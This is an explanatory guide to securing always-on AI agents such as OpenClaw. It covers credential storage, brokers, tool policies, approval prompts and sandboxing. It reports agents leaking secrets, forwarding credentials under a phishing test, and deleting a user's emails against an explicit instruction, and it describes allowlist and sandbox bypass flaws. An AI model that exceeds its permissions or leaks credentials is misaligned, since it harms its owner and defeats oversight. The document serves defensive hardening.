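Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts and usually passes on to any program it starts. A .env file is a text file that lists such values.

OpenClaw 2.0 moved sessions and transcripts into SQLite, which stores a database in one file, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. The upgrade also archives the old transcript files, so a password that someone pasted into a chat before the upgrade may now exist in both the database and the archive. A backup of the state folder copies both.

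Secrets can also end up in the model's context. When an agent opens a file that contains a key, the key goes to the model provider with the rest of the text. The blogger Roleke measured this by planting realistic fake secrets in six software projects and recording everything that coding agents sent to their providers. When asked to help set up a project, every agent sent at least one secret on every run, in all six projects. The test was small, and sending a key to a provider does not make it public, but it does put the key on computers the operator does not control.

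A secret can also reach the context indirectly, through a value derived from it. An optional OpenClaw setting replaced the owner's identity in the prompt with a scrambled version, using the gateway token for the scrambling if the operator had not set a separate secret. GCVE's *CVE-2026-32897* (2026) warns that someone who could see the prompts sent to a provider could work out the token. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.2.22. Using each secret for only one purpose avoids this kind of mistake.

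### Agents that read or save too much

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an AI coding assistant that leaked live credentials during a routine code review, including passwords for production systems and tokens for a personnel system. The assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all the computer's variables instead. It had also repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. Part of this account is the assistant's own admission, which is weak evidence without logs because a model can give a false explanation of its past actions, but Roleke's recordings make the behaviour plausible. A builder can reduce the risk with a tool that returns one named setting at a time and hides the values of passwords and keys.

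Saved approvals can leak secrets too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before it runs a command and offers a "don't ask again" option. If the developer chooses that option, Claude Code saves the command, including any password in it, to a settings file. Developers sometimes accidentally publish that file with the rest of a project.

The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub projects for this file in early November 2026. It found 104,185 copies, of which 1,122 (1.1%) contained what appeared to be a real secret (Reed, 2026, *SecBlog Weekly 011*). More than a third of the secrets were for direct database access. Apiiro did not test any of them, but one organisation it notified confirmed that its key still worked.

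InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of secrets, while Reed gives it as the number of files. Reed's version is more likely to be right because the 1,379 secrets in those files and the 1,160 that InfoQ lists for file history, shared settings and saved chats add up to Reed's overall total of 2,539.

Instruction files for agents have the same problem. Radware's *The New .env* found that in two-thirds of the repositories that had leaked a credential through such a file, the key appeared nowhere in the project's other documentation. A person who checked only the setup guide would have missed it.

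### The Moltbook exposure

A service may keep copies of the credentials it issues, and the agent's operator cannot protect those copies. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and exchange messages, exposed about 1.5 million agent tokens, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages. The cloud security company Wiz found the problem on 31 January 2026 and described it in *Hacking Moltbook*.

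Moltbook stored its data in Supabase, a hosted database service, and the code of its web pages contained a Supabase key. Publishing this key is normal, and it is safe as long as the database has rules about which rows each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had not set those rules, so anyone with the key could read and change everything.

An intruder with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent on Moltbook. The token did not give access to the owner's computer. But Wiz could also edit existing posts, so an intruder could have shown hostile instructions to thousands of agents that read the site.

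Moltbook's first repair protected the most sensitive tables but left public posts open to editing. Moltbook needed four rounds of fixes to close everything Wiz found, and the last came just under three hours after the report. The 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, so the number of people affected was much smaller than the number of tokens.

Moltbook could have reduced the damage by storing only a hash of each token, a one-way fingerprint that lets a service check a token without keeping it. Some private messages also contained OpenAI API keys that agents had shared with one another, so Moltbook's mistake exposed accounts at an unrelated company. Hashing tokens would not have protected those messages, but the agents could not have shared their OpenAI keys if they had never held them.

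### Four ways to store a secret

| Design | Where the real value is | Whether the agent's commands can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain file | In the file | Yes, if they run under the account that owns the file |
| Encrypted store | In the file, in scrambled form | Yes, if they can also reach the decryption key |
| Reference resolved at run time | In a vault or other source, then in the gateway's memory | Not from the configuration file, but perhaps from the source |
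| Credential broker | In a separate process | No, if they cannot reach the broker's files or memory |

A plain file depends on the operating system for protection. OpenClaw's developers recommend permissions that let only the owner's account open the state folder, and OpenClaw's audit command can apply them. These permissions keep out other people who use the computer, but not the agent, whose commands normally run under the owner's account.

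Encryption alone does not keep credentials safe. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* argues that it cannot help while every skill has the same access to the same keys. Auth0 sells a competing solution, but the argument is sound, because anyone who controls a program can decrypt any file that the program can.

Other agents do encrypt their stored secrets. ZeroClaw keeps the decryption key in a separate file on the same machine. According to comments in its code, the encryption prevents secrets from being published by accident or found by chance in a search. According to its *Secrets Management*, Netclaw also blocks the agent from reading the secret files and removes recognisable secrets from a tool's output before the model receives it.

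With a reference, the configuration contains only the name of a secret, so a leaked configuration file reveals no keys. The gateway looks up the value when it starts, from an environment variable, a file, its own store or an outside program. OpenClaw's *Secrets management* lists recipes for password managers and vaults such as 1Password, Bitwarden and HashiCorp Vault. But the gateway holds the values in memory, and plugins run inside its process. An agent that can run the lookup command under the gateway's login could also fetch the secret.

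Old copies can also expose a key after the owner has replaced it with a reference. For example, the agent can still read a copy in a forgotten .env file. OpenClaw's *Secrets runtime model* advises operators to treat the move to references as unfinished until they have removed old copies and an audit command finds no plaintext secrets.

A credential broker is a separate process that holds secrets and adds them to approved requests, so the agent never sees them. Several products now include one. Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* recommends this pattern and points to Gondolin, which runs an agent in a small virtual machine that contains only placeholders for its keys. According to NVIDIA's *How do I keep an AI coding agent from leaking my API*, its NemoClaw adds the model provider's key on the host, outside the agent's sandbox.

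Operators need to check which requests a broker covers. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, has a broker for its sandboxed tools. But Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* explains that the main program still makes its own model calls with keys from a .env file on the host.

### OpenClaw's Secret Store

Version 2.0 added a Secret Store that can supply both references and a broker. An agent can request a credential by name. The owner then types the value into a masked prompt, and the gateway puts it in the store instead of the chat.

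The owner has to choose the right type of entry when storing a credential in OpenClaw. OpenClaw adds "agent-readable" values as plain text to commands that run on the gateway's machine, so the agent can print them or send them elsewhere. OpenClaw leaves protected secrets out of those commands by default, and the control page does not display them after the owner saves them.

OpenClaw's documentation is inconsistent about whether an administrator can retrieve a protected secret. *Shared secret store and egress proxy* rules out any function that reveals one, while *Secrets* mentions a separate way for administrators to obtain the value. Operators should assume that anyone with administrative rights over the gateway can retrieve protected secrets.

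The Register's complaint about unencrypted secrets still appears to hold, because the documentation from late October 2026 doesn't mention encrypting the stored values. It describes a SQLite file that only the owner's account can open and directs operators who need stronger protection to an outside vault.

Encrypting the credential file at rest would protect any copy that someone obtained without the decryption key, for example from a backup, a synced folder or a project published by mistake. OpenClaw's developers recommend full-disk encryption, which protects the data on a stolen laptop that is switched off. It does not protect copies that have left the disk, so encrypting the file itself would still be an improvement.

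Neither would protect the secrets from an intruder on the running machine. An always-on gateway has to restart at night without anyone there to type a password, so it always needs access to the decryption key. An intruder who controls the gateway has that access too.

### A mail request through a broker

Suppose the sibling in the iPad errand saves a mail token as a protected secret and allows it to be used only at the mail service's exact address. The sibling also turns on OpenClaw's broker, which is off by default. The agent then runs a command to search the mailbox for the receipt.

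1. **Start.** The gateway starts the command and gives it a placeholder, a string that the mail service would reject. It also gives the command the broker's address and a random password for this one process.

2. **Request.** The command prepares a search request with the placeholder where the token belongs, and sends it through the broker.

3. **Inspection.** Encryption would normally stop anything between the command and the mail service from reading the request. The broker can read it because the gateway has set the command to trust certificates that the broker creates.

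4. **Check.** The broker checks the password, confirms that the placeholder belongs to this process and compares the destination with the token's permitted addresses. If anything fails to match, it refuses the request.

5. **Swap.** The broker replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request to the mail service over a new encrypted connection.

6. **Reply.** The mail service checks the token and returns the receipt. The broker passes the reply to the command, and the receipt enters the model's context.

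7. **End.** When the command exits, the broker cancels its access and closes its connections.

The model and the transcript never receive the token. If a hostile email leads the agent to send the placeholder to a stranger, the stranger gets a string that is useless outside the gateway. This holds even if the command bypasses the broker and contacts the stranger's server directly.

OpenClaw's broker automatically serves only commands that run on the gateway's machine, and sandboxed commands get neither placeholders nor access to the broker. A command outside the sandbox normally runs under the account that owns the Secret Store, so it can open the unencrypted database and read the real token. The broker is therefore better at preventing accidental leaks, such as a key printed in a transcript, than at stopping an outsider who controls the agent's shell. OpenClaw's developers acknowledge that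 their references do not stop an agent on the host from reading files, and they rely on the sandbox to prevent that.

A better arrangement runs the broker under a different user account or on a different machine from the agent's commands. OpenClaw's Crabbox plugin supports this in a narrower case. It can run a program on a leased Linux machine while the key for the program's model calls stays on the owner's computer.

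### Stopping misuse of the access

A broker can keep an agent's key from being stolen, but it doesn't stop the agent from misusing the access that key provides. Itay Yashar of the security company Varonis gave an OpenClaw agent a Gmail inbox filled with fake credentials and customer data, then ran four phishing simulations with models from Google and OpenAI. The newsletter tl;dr sec reports that the agent failed both tests based on social engineering. When asked for access to a test system, it forwarded cloud keys, database passwords and server logins to an outside Gmail address. A broker would have kept the agent's Gmail token secret, but it would still have added the token to the request that forwarded the other credentials.

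To limit such misuse, the broker has to check what each request does. For an agent that only searches mail, the rules could look like this:

| Check | Rule | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Allow only the mail service's address | Sending mail, if the service uses the same address for it |
| Method | Allow searching and reading, refuse sending and deleting | Reading mail unrelated to the task |
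| Content | Refuse requests that contain recognisable secrets | Private information in ordinary words |

OpenClaw's broker checks a request's destination but not its method. A method rule has to name the specific function as well as the type of web request, because some services use the same type for searching and for sending a message. A read-only token is simpler and more reliable than a method rule, so method rules are most useful when a service offers only broad tokens.

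An agent that must send mail needs different rules. The broker could let it send only to a list of known recipients, which would have stopped the forwarded message in Yashar's test. The agent could still send one customer's details to another customer on the list.

Content checks should cover responses as well as requests. OpenClaw's developers warn that a permitted service can return a credential in its response, which would expose the real value to the agent. clawbox, a small open-source broker, scans both requests and responses for known secrets and records every request. Its example also adds the credential to one named header, while OpenClaw's broker replaces placeholders anywhere in the address, headers or body. Using one header is safer because the real credential could appear in fewer places.

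OpenClaw can also use a list to limit where requests without secrets may go. The list covers only programs that use the broker, and a program can bypass the broker by opening its own connection. Enforcing the list on every program requires a network block outside the agent's control.

### Browser sessions, logs and old copies

A broker for API keys does little to protect accounts on websites where the agent is already signed in, because the browser sends its own session cookies. OpenClaw's developers advise turning off sync and password managers in the agent's separate browser profile where possible. Sync could bring the owner's saved logins into that profile. Connecting OpenClaw to the owner's existing Chrome session removes the separation entirely.

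Redaction replaces secrets with a mask before software displays or saves text. OpenClaw does this in its logs by default, and operators can add patterns for their own tokens and internal addresses. It also masks the exact values of secrets it has loaded through references. Matching exact values is more reliable than matching patterns, which can miss a password that resembles an ordinary word.

Every route to the data needs the same masking. Before version 2026.3.31, OpenClaw stored the private key for Nostr, a messaging protocol, as plain text in its configuration. One method of reading the configuration skipped redaction and returned the key, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41385* (2026). Masking a log also doesn't remove secrets from text the runtime has already sent to a model provider. Owners who need help with a fault can share the output of OpenClaw's status command instead of raw logs,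 because the command removes secrets.

Moving an old key into a better store does not remove earlier copies from backups, transcripts or a project's file history. It is safer to rotate the key by creating a new one, saving it in the store, revoking the old key and then confirming that the service rejects it. In OpenClaw, commands already running in the background keep the old key until they stop, so the operator also has to restart them.

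OpenClaw ignores model provider keys in a workspace's .env file, because a downloaded project could otherwise replace the owner's provider account with one an attacker controls. Operators put those keys in the gateway's settings instead, where a project file cannot override them.

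## Limiting the agent's actions and asking for approval

A credential broker can hide a mail token from an agent and still let the agent delete every message in the mailbox. To prevent that, the operator has to limit what the agent may do and decide which actions need a person's consent.

### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, had to run to a computer to stop an OpenClaw agent deleting her email. She had asked the agent to suggest messages to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). This worked for weeks on a test inbox, but when she connected her main inbox, the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

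Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that the main inbox was too large for the safeguards Yue had written into the prompt, and mentions "compaction effects". Compaction replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary so that the conversation fits in the model's context. If the summary omits an instruction, the model no longer receives it. The small test inbox could not reveal this problem. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent's reply afterwards included an apology and a promise that it would not happen again. That promise is only text in the conversation, so a later summary could omit it too.

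A read-only mail token would have been the surest way to prevent the deletion, because the mail service would have refused every request to delete. The token would have been enough for the agent's task, which was only to read mail and make suggestions. Blocking the agent's delete tool would also have worked if the agent had no other way to reach the mailbox, such as a shell command. Software that held each deletion until Yue approved it would have worked too.

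### How a tool policy works

A tool policy is a set of rules about which tools an agent may use and how. Ordinary code, not the model, applies the rules. For example, a policy could determine whether a family's agent may delete old photos when someone in the family's WhatsApp group asks it to.

1. **Caller and agent.** The gateway identifies the sender and the chat. An OpenClaw setting called a binding sends messages from this group to the restricted family agent, while the owner's private messages go to a different agent.

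2. **Available tools.** The runtime works out which tools the family agent may use. OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools* lists eight filters, including separate ones for the whole gateway, the model provider, the individual agent and the sandbox. Each filter can remove tools, but none can restore a tool that an earlier filter removed.

3. **Requested tool.** The runtime looks up the tool that the model has requested. The family agent has no tool for deleting files, so a request for one fails here.

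4. **Arguments.** If the tool is available, the runtime checks the details of the request, such as the file, recipient or amount.

5. **Decision.** The runtime allows the action, denies it or asks a person.

The code applies the same rules no matter how long the conversation is or what anyone has written in it, but OpenClaw's developers call safeguards in a prompt "soft guidance".

Operators need to know which rule applies when two conflict. In OpenClaw, a denial always overrides other rules. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, which covers an agent on its Azure cloud, also puts denials first, but a rule that allows a tool overrides one that requires approval. Any user can add an "allow" rule for a single conversation, so an administrator who wants to prevent an action has to deny it rather than just require approval.

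The filters also have to cover every tool. Before version 2026.4.20, OpenClaw added some bundled tools after the filters had run, so an agent could use tools that its operator had denied. Rapid7 lists this flaw as CVE-2026-44998. A second check immediately before each call would guard against this kind of mistake.

OpenClaw's policy filters tools by name, not by what they do. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* warns that an agent denied the "write" tool is not read-only if it can still run shell commands, because a command can also change files. The sandbox has to prevent those changes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for another route when someone refuses a request, so an agent can easily find this gap.

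### Three profiles

OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* includes settings for a personal agent, a family or work agent, and a public agent. An operator can build them in that order, removing access at each step.

**The personal agent** accepts instructions only from its owner. It runs outside the sandbox with every tool available, so it can do anything its user account can do. The earlier advice about a dedicated machine and separate accounts applies mainly to this agent.

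**The family or work agent** runs all its tools in a container. The operator makes its workspace read-only, allows the tool for reading files, and denies the tools for writing files, running commands and controlling a browser. Anyone in the group can ask for any file in the workspace, so the workspace should hold only files that everyone in the group may see.

One version of this profile also lets the agent send messages. By default, an OpenClaw agent with the message tool can write to other conversations and other messaging services. Two settings permit this, and the family profile turns both off, so the agent can write only in the current conversation.

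**The public agent** loses access to the workspace and the file-reading tool as well. The operator also denies it scheduled jobs, paired devices and the gateway's configuration. It keeps its messaging tools and some session tools.

| | Personal | Family or work | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where tools run | On the host | In a container | In a container |
| Files | Everything its user account can open | Its workspace, read-only | None |
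| Shell and browser | Yes | No | No |
| Messages | Any connected service | The current conversation | The permitted messaging services |
| Main remaining danger | Damage to anything on the machine | Disclosure of workspace files | Unwanted messages in the operator's name |

The published settings for the public agent need two corrections. They allow the agent to start new sessions and send messages to existing ones, although the same page advises denying both abilities to any agent that handles untrusted content. A public agent reads strangers' messages, so the operator should remove both abilities. The operator should also add the restriction on messages to other conversations, which the settings omit.

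All three agents can run on one gateway, but by default an agent outside the sandbox can read the other agents' conversations. The personal agent could therefore read text from strangers in the public agent's transcripts. The published profile limits this access for the whole gateway, but a separate gateway for the public agent would be safer.

### Why lists of permitted commands failed

An operator who cannot remove the shell might try to limit it to a list of harmless commands. OpenClaw's version of this control failed repeatedly. Suwansathit and colleagues classified 470 advisories and attributed 77 of them to the part of the program that decides which commands may run.

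Three of these flaws had the same cause. OpenClaw's checker predicted from a command's text which program would run and with which options, but the system then interpreted that text by its own rules, and the result could differ. In one case, the shell joined pieces of text that the checker had treated as separate. In another, the approved program contained many smaller programs, so approving it once could approve others. In the third, the checker blocked an option, but the program accepted a different spelling of it. Each flaw could let a forbidden command run without approval. OpenClaw's developers fixed all three in February 2026.

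Saved approvals had a similar flaw. Some programs, called wrappers, exist only to start another program, for example with a time limit. When a person chose "always allow" for a harmless command that used a wrapper, OpenClaw saved the approval for the wrapper. Later commands could then use that wrapper to start any program without approval. According to OSV, version 2026.2.22 fixes this by saving the approval for the inner program instead, and saves nothing if OpenClaw cannot identify that program.

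Fixing such flaws one at a time leaves the checker vulnerable to the next command that it and the shell interpret differently. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a checker that interprets commands as the shell would and rejects whatever it cannot interpret. They also suggest running permitted programs directly, which is simpler because there is no shell to reinterpret the text. The operator still has to consider what each permitted program can do.

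Since version 2026.8.1, choosing "always allow" in OpenClaw covers only the same command, with the same arguments, in the same folder. Earlier "always allow" approvals stop working after the upgrade. Rules that operators write by hand can still be much broader. For example, a rule that permits the Python interpreter permits any program written in Python. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such rules as common in Claude Code and essentially equivalent to allowing every command.

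### Narrow tools with typed arguments

A narrow tool performs one kind of action and accepts only certain details, called typed arguments. For example, a mail-archiving tool could require a message ID and a folder from a fixed list.

| | Shell command | Narrow archiving tool |
|---|---|---|
| What the model supplies | Any text | A message identifier and a folder |
| What the policy must determine | Which programs will run and what they will do | Whether the agent may move that message to that folder |
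| Worst result of one bad request | Anything the user account can do | One message in the wrong folder |

The tool's code has to enforce those limits. If it pastes the folder name into a shell command, a crafted name could again run arbitrary commands. The tool also needs a limit on repeated use, since an agent could otherwise archive an entire mailbox one message at a time.

Suwansathit and colleagues propose that each request also carry a record of who or what started it. The system could then check the whole request against one central policy.

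Sorting tools by their descriptions is less reliable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a language model labeled 100 unfamiliar tools by what they could do, such as delete, send or spend. Its labels exactly matched those of human reviewers for 69% of the tools, and met a looser test based on the main action for 90%. Yan deliberately included difficult cases. But the reviewers also saw only names, descriptions and input formats, so the test could not detect a tool that did something its description omitted. An operator should check important tools individually.

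### Protecting the agent's own configuration

These limits fail if the agent can change them. In early versions of OpenClaw, the route for sending commands to a paired computer could also be used to replace that computer's approval rules. Anyone who gained control of the route could add a program to the permitted list and then run it. The developers changed the route so that it could no longer be used to edit the approval rules. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a separate, more trusted route for changing them.

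OpenClaw has also restricted what the agent can change through its gateway tool. In July 2026 the tool could change a short list of low-risk settings, such as whether the agent responds only to messages that mention it. By late October the developers had removed the tool's ability to change any settings. The tool can still read the configuration and install updates when the owner requests them, so only the owner may use it.

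An agent that needs another change now has to request it through a separate tool, which translates the request into one of a set of defined operations. Sessions have full access by default, which lets permitted changes go ahead without a prompt. The personal agent, which has the most power and may read strangers' emails, therefore has the weakest protection. An owner who wants to confirm such changes has to choose a restricted mode, in which a person must approve them.

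Even a strict rule for the gateway tool does not protect the underlying files, because an agent that runs commands under the gateway's user account could edit them directly. The sandbox or a separate account has to block that access.

An agent that can control the screen might approve its own requests. On a Mac, OpenClaw hides approval windows from the agent's screenshots and blocks the agent's mouse and keyboard input while a request is waiting. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* warns that these protections do not cover browser automation or other companies' automation software.

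### What a person needs to see

Asking for approval helps only if the person can tell what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to the mishandling in 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions went ahead under automatic approval. In 31, the prompt displayed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script can look routine even though the script could contain anything.

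Most approval prompts in current products consist of a raw command on one line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Even a clear description of the action may not be enough, because the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. For example, sending a short summary to a customer looks harmless unless the person approving it knows that the agent took the figures from a confidential salary file.

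A good approval prompt for an email would therefore show the recipients, whether they are outside the company, the content, and where the agent got that content. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends stating whether the person can undo the action. OpenClaw can display the number of recipients, the amount of a payment or the audience for a post only if the tool's developer has supplied those facts. It does not infer them from the text of the command.

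### Binding approval to the exact action

The action that runs must be the one the person approved. Suppose the owner approves a command that runs a script to tidy a folder, and the agent edits the script before it runs. The command is the same, but it could now do something entirely different.

OpenClaw records the approved command, its folder and environment settings, and the contents of the script. It checks them again just before the run and blocks the command if anything has changed. If it cannot identify the one script file that a command will use, it will not run the command based on an approval. The check does not cover everything a program might load later or limit what an approved program does once it starts.

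An always-on agent may need approval when its owner is asleep. If nobody can answer an approval request, OpenClaw denies it by default. When these requests come from scheduled jobs, they go only to OpenClaw's own apps and other approved clients, not to chat channels.

The owner can choose "always allow" for a command in a scheduled job. This approval covers only that job and that exact command, and a substantial change to the job cancels it. The approval doesn't expire unless the operator sets a time limit, so the operator should review the list of approvals from time to time. These safeguards have no effect in OpenClaw's default mode, which never prompts for approval.

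### Evidence on approval fatigue

People who see many approval prompts tend to stop reading them. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts when they were tired or short of time. Repeated approval is therefore weak evidence that a person wants to allow an action permanently.

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands when an agent asks for approval. In a test environment, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, and once per session Anthropic replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

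In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the users are not necessarily careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to a whole plan than to a single command.

Anthropic also tested an automatic reviewer, a model that checks each action before it runs. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so combining the two reviews would have raised the total to 89.6%.

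Anthropic used these results to justify making its own product the default. The testers may also have been less careful than real users, because they were working on someone else's project and a mistake wouldn't affect them. But this doesn't explain the decline during a session as easily, because they had no stake at the start either.

Yan's experiment gives a more favourable picture of human review. In it, 113 people without a software background went through a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and a third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money and deleting things.

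The group with standing rules did worst, letting through 148 of its 245 unrequested actions (about 60%), while the group that approved each action let through about 40%. People with standing rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and they tended to say yes when asked. They personally approved 133 of the 148 actions that got through.

Yan's participants may have caught more than Anthropic's because they saw plain descriptions of everyday actions instead of shell commands. They also saw at most 18 prompts, too few to show the decline that Anthropic found after 50. Together, the two studies support short, clear requests, but neither tested an always-on agent over weeks of real use.

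### A day of 200 actions

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day. Ten of them are irreversible, and one of those ten is a serious mistake. The agent could ask its owner to approve all 200 actions or only the irreversible ones.

| | Approve all 200 | Approve only the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Time at 15 seconds each | 50 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Time at one minute each | 3 hours 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
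| Chance of catching the mistake | About 8% | About 17% |

The last row uses the rates from Anthropic's study. If the owner catches 17% of mistakes in the first 50 prompts and 5% in the remaining 150, and the mistake is equally likely to come at any prompt, the average catch rate is 8%. The real rates for mail or payments could be quite different.

Asking less often roughly doubles the chance of catching the mistake, but at these rates the owner would still miss it about five times in six. The owner would have time to spend a full minute on each of the 10 requests, which might help, though Anthropic did not test that.

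The other 190 actions now run without a person's consent, so the operator has to sort them correctly. Reading a confidential document changes nothing, for example, but the agent may include private information from it in a later message. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) warns that whether an action is risky depends on its context and on how much risk the person will accept. It compares a system that asks five times a day with one that asks 500 times, and the result supports asking selectively, but it comes from modelling, not tests on people.

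### Asking less often

Sandboxing can remove many approval prompts, because commands that cannot reach anything important do not need individual approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Removing these prompts is safe only if the operator has configured the sandbox correctly.

Automatic review is another option. OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* describes four levels of access:

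| Mode | Files | Who reviews commands that need approval |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read within the session's folder | Nobody, because commands are off |
| Guarded | Read and write within that folder | A person |
| Workspace | Read and write within that folder | A model, which can pass the decision to a person |
| Full | No restrictions | Nobody |

The workspace mode suits an agent that has to work overnight, but the reviewing model can make mistakes. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Anthropic's reviewer still missed 7% of deliberately constructed attacks after improvements. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, argues that commercial agents often force people to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they can barely control. Fixed rules restore some of that control. For instance, Anthropic's reviewer is designed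 never to approve sending secrets to outsiders, and organisations can add their own prohibitions.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. But its testers approved many dangerous commands, so an operator should not rely on that review alone. It is safer to deny actions the agent never needs and make the others reversible where possible. A mail tool that can move messages to the bin but cannot empty it would have let Yue recover all the deleted emails.

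## Isolating the agent's computer and network

A tool policy covers only the requests that pass through it. A permitted command can start other programs, and a software flaw can let an intruder bypass the policy. The operator therefore also needs to isolate the environment where the agent runs. NanoClaw's *Security model* describes an open-source agent designed around such isolation.

### Four places to run an agent

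An agent can run under a separate user account, in a container, in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) or on a separate device. How much protection each option gives depends largely on whether the agent shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices.

| | What it shares with the owner's machine | What a break-out requires | Cost in convenience |
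|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | The kernel, installed programs, the network and files open to all accounts | A flaw in the operating system or a careless file permission | Low: the owner has to share files deliberately |
| Container | The kernel and any folders the operator makes visible inside | A flaw in the kernel or the container software, or a dangerous shared folder | Moderate: missing programs and blocked connections |
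| Virtual machine | The hardware and the software that runs the virtual machine | A flaw in that software, or a dangerous shared folder | Higher: more memory and a second system to update |
| Separate device | The local network and any accounts used on both machines | An attack over the network, or a login that works on both | Highest: another machine to buy and maintain |

A separate account is easy to set up and keeps the agent's commands out of the owner's private files. Neither a separate account nor an ordinary container gives much protection against a flaw in the kernel. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* explains that programs in a container call the host's kernel directly, so a kernel flaw could let them escape the container.

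A program called gVisor adds a layer that handles most of those calls itself. The slowdown depends on the work. Pure calculation runs at almost full speed, but programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. gVisor might therefore slow a coding agent badly, but probably not an agent that sorts mail.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not directly expose the host. Firecracker can start a small virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Anthropic still rates virtual machines as the most demanding of these software methods. It also warns that they are not automatically safer than gVisor, because their security depends on the software that runs them.

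The separate device can also be rented. Microsoft offers cloud PCs for agents, and a company can discard one after an intrusion. But running an agent on a separate device does not protect the owner's accounts. The agent can still empty a mailbox if it holds a token that permits deletion. It may also be able to reach other devices on the home network, or run commands on a laptop that the owner has paired with the gateway.

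A virtual machine or spare computer is worth the trouble for an agent that runs commands and reads strangers' messages. A separate account is a reasonable minimum for an agent with a few narrow tools.

### Isolating the whole agent or only its tools

With OpenClaw, the operator can put the whole gateway in a container, or leave the gateway on the host and run only the agent's tools in a sandbox. The two arrangements protect different things, apart from any folders the operator shares with the container.

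| | Only the tools in a sandbox | The whole agent in one container |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent's commands read the owner's files? | No | No |
| Can the agent's commands read the gateway's secrets? | No | Yes, if they run under the same account |
| Can an intruder in the gateway read the owner's files? | Yes | No |

When the gateway stays on the host, its channel logins, model provider keys, transcripts and memory stay there too. OpenClaw also runs plugins inside the gateway process, so a malicious plugin runs outside the tool sandbox. The sandbox also doesn't protect against most flaws in the gateway itself.

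Sandboxed commands do not inherit the gateway's environment variables, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*. If an operator passes a key into the container for a skill to use, the agent's commands can also read it, as can anyone able to inspect Docker's settings on the host.

Combining a containerized gateway with sandboxed tools creates a security risk. A gateway inside a container cannot create sandboxes by itself, so it must use the host's copy of Docker through a connection called the control socket. A program with access to that socket can start a new container with access to almost any of the host's folders. An intruder who took over the gateway could then reach the files that the gateway's own container was supposed to protect.

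If the gateway runs in a virtual machine with its own copy of Docker, the Docker socket controls only the containers inside that virtual machine. The tool sandbox still keeps the agent's commands away from the gateway's secrets.

### How settings undo a sandbox

Sandboxing was still off by default in October 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend*. If an operator configures the container in detail but forgets to turn sandboxing on, commands run on the host. OpenClaw has an audit command that checks for this mistake. Explicitly selecting the sandbox as the place to run commands is also safer than leaving the choice automatic, because with the explicit setting OpenClaw refuses to run a command when no sandbox is available.

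The "non-main" setting sandboxes every session except the agent's main one. In an installation configured by hand, all private messages go to the main session by default, so requests from every approved sender can run on the host. If the owner asks the agent to summarise a hostile email in the main session, any command the agent runs as a result also runs on the host. The "all" setting sandboxes the main session too.

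Shared folders are another common weakness. An operator can mount a folder from the host, which makes it visible inside the container. The sandbox does not protect a mounted folder, and even read-only access can expose keys. Anthropic recommends removing .env files, cloud logins and private keys from a project before mounting it, or copying in only the source files the agent needs.

Mounting Docker's control socket inside a sandbox is worse, for the reason already given. Making the mount read-only does not help, because a program can still send requests through the socket.

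OpenClaw now refuses to mount the socket, system folders and common credential folders, such as the one for SSH keys. It checks where links lead, so a link with an innocent name does not get around the rule. It also refuses folders outside the agent's workspace, but a setting whose name begins with "dangerously" lifts that restriction.

Some settings deliberately let commands run outside the sandbox. OpenClaw's "elevated" mode runs commands on the host or a paired device, and its developers warn operators not to enable it for strangers. An administrator can also exempt a single chat from sandboxing. The exemption persists through restarts and resets, so one granted for a quick repair may still be in force months later.

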